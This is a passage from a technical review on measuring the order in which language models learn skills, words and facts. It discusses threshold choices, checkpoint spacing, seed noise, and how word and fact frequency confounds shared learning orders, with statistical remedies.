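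Suppose a strong and a weak model learn 79 tasks in the same order. The strong model then learns 12 reversal tasks, while the weak model's accuracy on them stays at zero. If the relative rule ranks those 12 tasks first for the weak model, rho between the two models' orders falls from 1 to 0.31. The orders of two weak models would still match, because both would have the same tasks first. This would produce the pattern in Liu and colleagues' relative correlations, which are much higher within groups of similar models than between groups. Whether this happened depends on how their code handled tasks with a best accuracy of zero, since the paper's definition makes no exception for them.

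Checkpoint spacing can also limit the correlation. Suppose two models learn 91 tasks in the same order, and one has enough early checkpoints to separate all of them. The other learns 70 tasks before its first checkpoint, so those 70 tie. The highest possible rho is then

√(1 − (70³ − 70) / (91³ − 91)) = 0.74

Twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens are 50 billion tokens apart, so a strong model can pass many low thresholds before the first checkpoint. Relative thresholds may be more prone to this, because a model reaches half of its own best accuracy sooner than it reaches 80% accuracy.

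Billa used much closer checkpoints, every 100 steps for the first 10,000, but even these could not always separate the tasks. The smallest network learned medium-difficulty addition at step 5,700, modular arithmetic at 6,500 and multiplication at 6,900. A network with 85 million weights learned the same three at steps 3,500, 3,600 and 3,500. The larger network's times differ by at most one checkpoint, so they are little evidence that the two networks learn arithmetic in different orders.

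A threshold near a task's final level can also make the order unstable. Suppose tasks V and W follow the exponential curves used above. V has a time scale of s = 100 and levels off at 82%, while W has s = 150 and levels off at 90%. At an 80% threshold, the model learns V at time 371 and W at time 330. If V levels off at 84% in another run, the model learns it at time 304, before W. V has the shorter time scale in both runs, but a change of two percentage points in its final level reverses the order.

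Ordinary fluctuations between checkpoints can be at least that large. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models that trained on an artificial bracket language before ordinary text with models that did not. In one comparison on a grammar test, the model with the extra training was 2.93 points ahead at step 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 10,000, it was 0.28 points behind, and it led at only two of the six. When the same models were compared on their average scores over several other tasks, the differences were much steadier and none reversed direction.

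### Other studies that varied the definition

A shared order can still appear under a relative threshold. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on the same text with different seeds. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on 96 sets of paired sentences, in which the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They counted a skill as learned when a model's smoothed accuracy on it reached 90% of that model's final accuracy. They ranked only the 64 skills on which every model ended above chance, so that shared failures could not inflate the result. The average correlation between the models' learning orders was 0.743.

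That is close to the absolute-threshold results of Liu and colleagues and well above their relative ones. However, the 48 GPT-2 models were more alike, since they shared an architecture and training text. A relative threshold may therefore produce strong agreement between runs that differ only in seed and weaker agreement between models that differ in size and training data. In that case, part of the low correlation between OLMo and Pythia would come from a real difference in how they learn.

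The definition used by Evanson and colleagues doesn't fully remove the influence of final accuracy either, because it measures the fraction from zero instead of from chance, which is 50% on these tests. A skill that ends at 55% has a threshold of 49.5%, which a model can meet by guessing. If the models tend to do poorly on the same skills, this alone will make all of them appear to learn those skills early.

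Changing what is measured can matter more than changing the threshold. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt, 2025) tracked 305 words in small GPT-2 models using nine measures. The usual measure is the probability of a word in places where it occurs. Others measured whether the model also avoided the word where it doesn't belong, or compared the model's probabilities with those of a much larger model. A word counted as learned when its curve levelled off, so that neighbouring values were close together.

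Apart from a few extreme cutoffs, different cutoffs for "close" mostly gave highly correlated learning times. Different measures mostly gave weakly or negatively correlated times, although the measures based on places where the word occurs agreed fairly well with each other. The measures may disagree because networks learn where a word fits and where it doesn't at different times. Ficarra and colleagues also note that Chang and Bergen's conclusions changed little when they varied the cutoff, while Ma and colleagues (2024) found important differences.

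### Checks on a shared order

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis at several thresholds. A shared order that appears at 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% can't be the result of one lucky choice of threshold. But it could still come from final accuracy or shared failures, which affect the results at every absolute threshold. Researchers should also report how well final accuracies agree between models and how many tasks both models in each pair failed. If rankings by final accuracy agree between models almost as well as rankings by learning time do, the evidence for shared timing is weak.

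Another check is to recompute the correlation using only the tasks that both models learned. It will usually fall even if the order is real, because the remaining tasks differ less in difficulty. Suppose two models' underlying orders have a correlation of 0.80, the noise is the same for all tasks, and difficulty is normally distributed. Dropping the hardest third would lower the correlation to about 0.65. If the models agreed much less and 30 shared failures had raised the correlation to 0.81, it would be about 0.39 among the remaining tasks. A fall to 0.4 would therefore be a cause for concern, unlike a fall to 0.65.

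Researchers can also address this problem without dropping any tasks by modifying the significance test. They can leave the unlearned tasks in last place, shuffle only the learned ones, and count how often the shuffled orders agree at least as closely as the real ones. In the example with 30 shared failures, the shuffled orders would have an average correlation of 0.69 instead of 0, so an observed correlation of 0.7 would be close to what chance produces.

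To check the influence of test length, researchers can draw the same number of questions for every task and repeat the draw many times. If short tests created the shared order, that order should weaken when all tests are equally short. Drawing different questions for each model also removes agreement caused by a selection that happens to be easy. Longer tests are better when available. *Olmo 3* switched its own evaluations from subsets of 1,000 questions to full test sets after measuring how noisy each benchmark was.

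Training the same model with several seeds is the best way to find out whether noise is hiding a shared order. Liu and colleagues used one run of each model, so their low relative correlations could reflect either different orders or unstable measurements. The ten Pythia runs with 410 million weights from van der Wal and colleagues could help distinguish these possibilities. If relative-threshold orders from those runs correlated at only 0.5 with each other, a correlation of 0.5 with another model would be about as high as one could expect. If they correlated at 0.9, noise would be a much less plausible explanation for the low agreement with OLMo-2 13B.

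Several runs are especially important for skills that a model can only just learn, because a single run might learn such a skill early or not at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) approximated separate training runs by resetting the upper layers of two small Qwen2.5 models and continuing their training, 80 times for each mixture of data. It describes the resulting scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as clustered.

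Researchers can find the noisiest benchmarks from a single training run, which is cheaper than training ten models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten models with a billion weights each, varying their starting weights and data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also tended to fluctuate a lot over the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Researchers can use these fluctuations to decide which tasks need more questions, but not to estimate how much learning times differ between seeds.

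Researchers can also test a definition on items that should have no shared order. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to produce 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of the 16 input bits. The outputs were about equally difficult by design, and networks with different seeds learned them in different orders and at different times. An analysis that finds a strong shared order in such data is probably measuring something other than learning, such as test length or the treatment of ties.

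## How much of a shared order comes from how often things occur in the data?

The 16 output bits in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment were equally difficult, and they were also equally common, because every training example included all of them. But in ordinary text, "the" is thousands of times more common than "giraffe", and a language model gets far more practice at ending sentences than at naming the currency of Mongolia. If networks learn common things first, two networks trained on similar text will learn things in a similar order even if they have little else in common. This is a frequency confound, meaning agreement or disagreement between learning orders that comes from how often items occur in the training data.

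### Exposures divided by frequency

Suppose a network has to encounter an item n times before it learns it, and the item occurs at rate f. Then

learning time = n / f

Here n measures how hard the item is for the network, while f depends only on the data. The table shows two invented facts in two collections of text.

| Fact | Exposures needed | Collection 1: occurrences per million tokens | Learned after | Collection 2: occurrences per million tokens | Learned after |
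|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 2 million tokens | 2 | 50 million tokens |
| B | 20 | 2 | 10 million tokens | 50 | 0.4 million tokens |

B is the easier fact, but a network trained on the first collection learns it five times later than A.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log(learning time) = log n − log f

If n and f are unrelated, the variances of log n and log f add. Suppose log f has a standard deviation of 2 and log n has a standard deviation of 1. With natural logarithms, frequencies then typically differ from the average by a factor of about 7, and the exposures needed by a factor of about 3. The variance of log learning time is 2² + 1² = 5.

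If two networks are trained on the same data, and what is difficult for one is unrelated to what is difficult for the other, their log learning times share only the variance from frequency. The correlation between those times is then 4/5, or 0.8. A researcher would see a strong shared order even though difficulty contributes nothing to it.

The correlation between learning orders can also understate how similar the items' difficulty is in two networks. If each item has the same n in both networks, but the networks train on collections with unrelated frequencies, the correlation is only 0.2, even though each item is equally difficult for both.

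Real collections of text fall between these extremes. Chang and Bergen compared their training text, from books and Wikipedia, with transcripts of speech to young children. The log frequencies of the words they studied correlated at 0.78 between the two. With the same standard deviations as above, networks trained on two collections this different would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.78, or 0.62, even if what was difficult for one network was unrelated to what was difficult for the other.

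Training models on different data therefore does little to remove the confound. The average correlation of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues report includes models trained on different collections. Amber and Crystal, for example, have a correlation of 0.87, although Amber's data are mostly natural language and Crystal's are oriented towards code. But a skill that is common in one large collection of text is likely to be common in another.

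### Why common patterns might come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived learning times for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Such a network can learn several patterns that link inputs to outputs. Let s be the strength of one pattern in the data, and u the strength with which the network represents it. Training moves u from a small starting value u₀ towards s. If the patterns don't interfere with each other, the time to reach u is

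t = (τ / 2s) × ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

where τ is larger when the updates to the weights are smaller. With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 10 is halfway to its final value at time 0.46, and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. The weaker pattern takes 7.5 times as long, so learning time is roughly inversely proportional to strength.

A pattern's strength is a sum over all the training examples, so it increases both with the number of examples that contain the pattern and with how much difference the pattern makes to the output. The relation between strength and frequency is simplest when every item has its own separate input and output. If such an item makes up a share p of the training examples, the same derivation gives the formula with 2ps in place of 2s, where s now describes only the size of the required output. Learning time is then exactly inversely proportional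 to p, as in the n/f model.

Saxe and colleagues also show that patterns can differ in strength when all items are equally common. They trained a network on 32 items whose features came from a branching tree, so many items shared some features and few shared others. Each item appeared once in the training set, but the network learned the patterns at very different times. Image classifiers usually train on every image once per epoch, so the frequency of each image can't explain a shared order, but the number of other images that resemble it might. A simple nonlinear network behaved much like the linear ones on the tree data, although Saxe and colleagues expect this to depend on the problem.

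Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply a similar idea to skills. They propose that a network's abilities consist of separate units, called quanta, and that networks learn the units most often useful for prediction first. In one version of the model, a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each unit. In another, the number of training steps needed is inversely proportional to how often the unit is useful.

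They tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The tasks were equally complex, but the rarest was about 6,000 times rarer than the most common. The networks learned each task suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency. Any two networks that learn tasks in order of frequency will also learn them in a similar order to each other. The equally common outputs in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment had no shared order, so unequal frequencies can apparently create one where there would otherwise be none.

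Under the model, frequency could also explain why networks tend to learn composite skills after their parts. A text that requires a composite skill, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", also requires both of its parts, so each part must be at least as common as the whole. A network would therefore usually learn the parts first because of frequency alone, even if it didn't need them to learn the combination. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent but acknowledge that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, may be more realistic. The order of learning alone isn't enough to tell whether frequency or dependence is responsible.

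### Words

Chang and Bergen measured the effect of frequency directly, using the logarithms of the halfway-point learning times for their 611 words. Their four models, a GPT-2, a BERT and two LSTMs, trained on the same text. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. One LSTM used only the words before the one it had to predict, and the other also used the words after it.

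The table shows how much of the variation in learning times a word's log frequency explained, both alone and together with the word's length, part of speech and concreteness, and the length of the sentences around it.

| | Four language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Log frequency alone | 91–94% | 1% |
| All five properties | 92–95% | 43% |

For the models, the other four properties added almost nothing. The words that all four models learned earliest, including "a", "and" and "she", were in the top 3% by frequency. The words they learned last, including "giraffe" and "popsicle", were in the bottom 15%. Children start with words like "ball" and "no", and they learn "if" late although it is more common than 90% of the words in the speech they hear. The strong link with frequency therefore doesn't hold for word learning in general, though the texts and tests also differed between the models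 and the children.

With percentages this high, the learning order can't differ much between models. If frequency explains 91% of the variation in learning times in each of two models, the correlation between their learning times must be at least 0.91 − 0.09, or 0.82. It would be that low only if the remaining 9% were exactly reversed between the models. If the remainders were unrelated, the correlation would be 0.91. A researcher comparing these models would almost certainly find a shared order, but it would be little evidence of anything beyond frequency.

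Some of this effect comes from the definition of learning, which is easier to meet for common words than for rare ones. For the word "for" in one of the LSTMs, a random guess has a surprisal of 14.9 bits and the model's best result is 4.4 bits, so the halfway point, where the word counts as learned, is about 9.7 bits. But "for" makes up nearly 1% of English text, so a model that ignored context and predicted each word at its overall frequency would have a surprisal of about 7 bits on it, which already counts as learned. Chang and Bergen found that all four models went through an early stage in which their predictions came close to these overall frequencies. For a rare word like "lollipop", predicting from overall frequency is worse than guessing at random, so the model has to use context to reach the halfway point.

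Chang and Bergen found that each property's effect mostly kept the same direction at other cutoffs. Frequency may still have mattered more at some cutoffs than at others.

### Phases that many models share

Frequency also helps to explain similarities between language models with quite different designs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The models included transformers, the usual design for language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. Some had trained on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and others on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

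At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the log-probability that the model gave to each of tens of thousands of words in context. They used three measures:

- the word's overall frequency
- its probability after the previous four words, estimated from counts of short word sequences
- the similarity in meaning between the word and its context

The models went through the same phases. They first came to rely heavily on overall frequency, then shifted towards the longer word sequences, and finally changed more slowly. At the peak of the first phase, the three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probability, depending on the model. The share fell afterwards, but it stayed at or above half at every point after the first 128 steps.

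Michaelov and colleagues got nearly the same results when they took the word counts from the collection that a model had not trained on. This fits the earlier calculation, in which two collections with similar frequencies produce similar orders. So frequency could still be the cause when models trained on different data go through the same phases.

However, these percentages describe the probabilities at one checkpoint, not when models learned particular items. They also don't measure the effect of word frequency alone. A model that predicts text well has to match fairly closely how often words really follow each other, so some of the fit just reflects good prediction. The three measures also lost the most explanatory power late in the training of the largest Pythia models, when those models were starting to do better than smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Simple word statistics may therefore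 explain the order in which models learn words much better than the order in which they learn to translate or reason.

### Facts

Models are also more likely to recall facts that occur often in the data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency strongly predicts recall in all the languages tested. The relation appeared early in pretraining and became stronger over six checkpoints.

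*From Data to Knowledge* trained eight models of four designs on Wikipedia. They correctly answered 26% to 33% of questions about facts with fewer than 1,024 counted occurrences, and 79% to 89% of questions about more common facts. Different models therefore tend to fail on the same rare facts, and these shared failures are another way frequency can raise the correlation between learning orders.

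Frequency doesn't fully determine which facts a model learns and retains, though. The model in *LMEnt* learned 8% of the facts in the rarest group (1 to 10 occurrences) and forgot 5.2% of those in the most common group (more than 1,000). The study suggests that when a fact first appears and how the text refers to the people or things involved may also matter.

All these comparisons use facts that differ in many ways besides frequency. For example, texts mention famous people more often and also describe them in more varied ways. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoided this problem by inserting invented facts at different rates into the pretraining text of models with 360 million weights. Each doubling of the number of exposures raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by roughly the same amount. In the n/f model, this suggests that n varies widely even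 between invented facts. If every fact needed the same number of exposures, accuracy would jump at that number.

### Experiments that change the frequencies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, controlled the frequencies completely. They trained transformers with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on sentences about these people, using wording that had not appeared for the same person in training.

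The models first learned which answers were common overall. Their performance then plateaued before they began to learn facts about individuals. When all the people were equally common, the plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appeared half as often, so the number of biographies per person before the plateau ended hardly changed, as the n/f model predicts.

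Other results don't fit the model as well. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people more common than others, the plateau became shorter. They made the frequency of the kth most common person proportional to 1/kᵃ, so everyone is equally common when a = 0, and the second most common person appears half as often as the first when a = 1. The plateau was shortest when a was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people.

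During the plateau, the models developed attention patterns for looking up information by name. To test whether these patterns mattered, Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Training on people who appear often in the data can therefore prepare a network to learn about people who appear rarely. This means the number of exposures a rare item needs depends on how common the other items are.

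The effect of frequency also depends on the algorithm that updates the weights. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two odd-or-even tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas the n/f model predicts ten times as long. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one.

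In a simplified mathematical model of two skills, the rarer skill's learning time was roughly proportional to 1/f under plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Under a method that uses only the direction of each change, the rarer skill never took more than about twice as long, however rare it was. The common skill determined nearly all the directions at first, but once the network had learned it, the updates for the rare skill were full size. The experiment with the real network used Adam, which came between these two methods. Adam and its variants are widely used for language models, so the n/f model may often exaggerate how much rarity delays learning.

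If an item that is ten times rarer always took twice as long to learn, learning time would be proportional to n/f^0.3, and the standard deviation that comes from frequency in the earlier calculation would fall from 2 to 0.6. Two networks that share only their data would then have a correlation of 0.36/1.36, or 0.27, instead of 0.8. But one experiment with two tasks can't establish a general exponent, and Chang and Bergen's results show that frequency can still dominate when it varies enough between items.

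### Removing frequency with statistics

The easiest remedy is a partial rank correlation, which estimates how well two learning orders agree after allowing for their relation to frequency. Let r₁₂ be the rank correlation between the two orders, and let r₁f and r₂f be their correlations with the ranking by frequency, from most to least common. Then

partial rho = (r₁₂ − r₁f × r₂f) / √((1 − r₁f²)(1 − r₂f²))

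Suppose two orders have a correlation of 0.81 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with frequency. The partial rho between them, controlling for frequency, is (0.81 − 0.7225)/(1 − 0.7225), or about 0.32. This result is very sensitive to the correlation with frequency.

| Correlation of each order with frequency | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial rho when the orders correlate at 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

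An overall correlation of 0.81 is therefore compatible with strong agreement that frequency doesn't explain, or with no such agreement. Chang and Bergen give a real example of such a drop, although they compare two measures instead of two models. A word's learning time had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.92 with the lowest surprisal the model reached for it, but only 0.22 to 0.46 after they removed the effect of log frequency.

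If the networks were trained on different collections, researchers need to count frequencies separately in each one. They can then predict each network's learning order from its own collection's frequencies and correlate the residuals. In the example where difficulty is perfectly correlated across the networks but the frequencies are unrelated, this would raise the correlation from 0.2 to 1.

These corrections work fully only if the frequency counts are accurate. In the earlier example of two networks that share their data but nothing about difficulty, the correct partial correlation is 0. The table shows the partial correlation a researcher would find with imperfect counts.

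| Correlation between counted and true log frequency | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation that remains | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Even when the counts have a correlation of 0.9 with the true frequencies, more than half of the original 0.8 remains. The researcher might then conclude that the networks share an order that frequency can't explain.

Researchers can also match items on frequency, by dividing them into groups of similar frequency and comparing learning orders only within each group. The groups have to be narrow. In the same example, if the most common item in a group is ten times as common as the rarest and the others are spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale, the correlation within the group is still 0.31. If it is only twice as common, the correlation falls to 0.04. But if there are 91 skills and their log frequencies follow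 a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, even the largest of these twofold groups would contain only about 13 skills, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Matching is more practical for words and facts, since researchers can test thousands of them.

### Counting exposures instead of time

Researchers can also count how many exposures to each item the network needed to learn it, instead of measuring the learning time. Under the n/f model, this count is n, which removes the frequency confound. Fact A in the earlier table takes 100 exposures in both collections, even though its learning times are 2 million and 50 million tokens.

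Counting exposures instead of steps can introduce a new confound if the n/f model is wrong. Suppose learning time is proportional to n/f^0.3. The number of exposures at the moment of learning is then proportional to n × f^0.7, so common items seem to need more exposures than rare ones. For two networks that share only their data, switching from steps to exposures would raise the correlation from 0.27 to 0.66.

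Widely spaced checkpoints cause a similar error. Suppose a model learns 30 items at various times before its first checkpoint, at 50 billion tokens. The researcher knows only that the model had learned all of them by then, so the items would tie if learning time were measured in steps. If it were measured in exposures, the researcher would assign each item its frequency multiplied by 50 billion, which ranks the items purely by frequency, with the rarest first. If the same thing happens with a second model, the two exposure rankings of these items will agree perfectly.

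### Training on altered frequencies

The most direct way to test the effect of frequency is to change it. Researchers could insert two sets of invented facts into ordinary text, with set A ten times as common as set B, then train a second network with the frequencies swapped. The order in which the networks learn the sets should reverse if frequency determines it, and stay the same if the sets differ in difficulty by more than the frequencies can overcome.

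The share of reversals also indicates how strongly frequency affects learning time. If log n has a standard deviation of 1 and every fact has the same n in both networks, the n/f model predicts a reversal for about 90% of pairs with one fact from each set. If a tenfold difference in frequency only doubles the learning time, the predicted share is about 38%.

Swapping frequencies is better than just making some facts more common, because it keeps the overall mixture of common and rare facts the same. The biography experiments showed that changing that mixture can affect how quickly a network learns everything else. The main disadvantage of swapping is that it requires training more networks. Results for invented facts also may not apply to natural ones, which appear in many contexts and are often connected to other facts the model has learned.

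### What counts as an occurrence?

Frequency is easy to count for words but harder for facts. *From Data to Knowledge* counts a fact whenever its two parts appear in the same sentence. A sentence that mentions both the Boeing 747 and Boeing's aircraft division counts as an exposure to the fact that Boeing makes the 747, even if the sentence is about something else. The method also misses facts that are stated across two sentences or with a pronoun in place of a name. The study estimates from a fitted curve that the models answer about 12% of questions correctly when the count is zero. These correct answers may come from missed occurrences, educated guesses or inferences from other facts.

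Counting only one of the two parts is even less precise. Many texts mention a person without stating the fact in question, so the count exceeds the true number of exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests this overcounting as a reason models seem to learn facts more slowly in natural text than in controlled experiments.

It is less clear what counts as an occurrence of a skill. For turning "run" into "running", it might be any appearance of "running", any verb ending in "-ing", or only a passage that contains both forms of the same verb. These definitions could give enormously different counts and rank skills in different orders. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the model also has to work out the task from examples in the prompt, which is a separate skill with its own frequency.

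Michaud and colleagues tried to discover skills without defining them in advance. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and a group's size gives a rough estimate of how often the model uses that skill. But the method assigns each token to a single skill, while they think most tokens probably involve several, and they found that the distribution of group sizes was quite uncertain. Such estimates would be too imprecise to remove the confound, because much of it remains even with counts that are 90% correlated with the true counts.

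### Frequency as a real cause

Frequency may be a real cause of the order in which networks learn things, rather than an error to remove. If two language models learn "and" before "giraffe" because "and" is more common, they still learn these words in the same order. Someone monitoring a new model trained on similar web text can use that order to predict what the model will learn earlier or later, whatever the cause. Removing the effect of frequency would discard much of the information this prediction relies on.

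Removing the effect of frequency makes sense for the different question of whether the same things are hard for different networks to learn with equal practice. Even then, a statistical correction can remove too much, because it also subtracts some of any effect of properties correlated with frequency. In Chang and Bergen's data, log frequency had a correlation of −0.64 with a word's concreteness and −0.49 with its length. If simple skills are usually common because people use them constantly, a partial correlation will count the effect of their simplicity as an effect of frequency. Only experiments that change frequency or simplicity while holding the other fixed can separate the two effects.

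The distinction matters when the training data change. Suppose a developer doubles the share of computer code in the next model's data. If models learn programming skills late mainly because code is rare, these skills should move earlier in the order, and under the n/f model their learning time should fall by up to half. If models learn them late because they depend on other skills, the extra code will help much less. The developer can use the order measured on the old data to predict the new one only by knowing which explanation is right.
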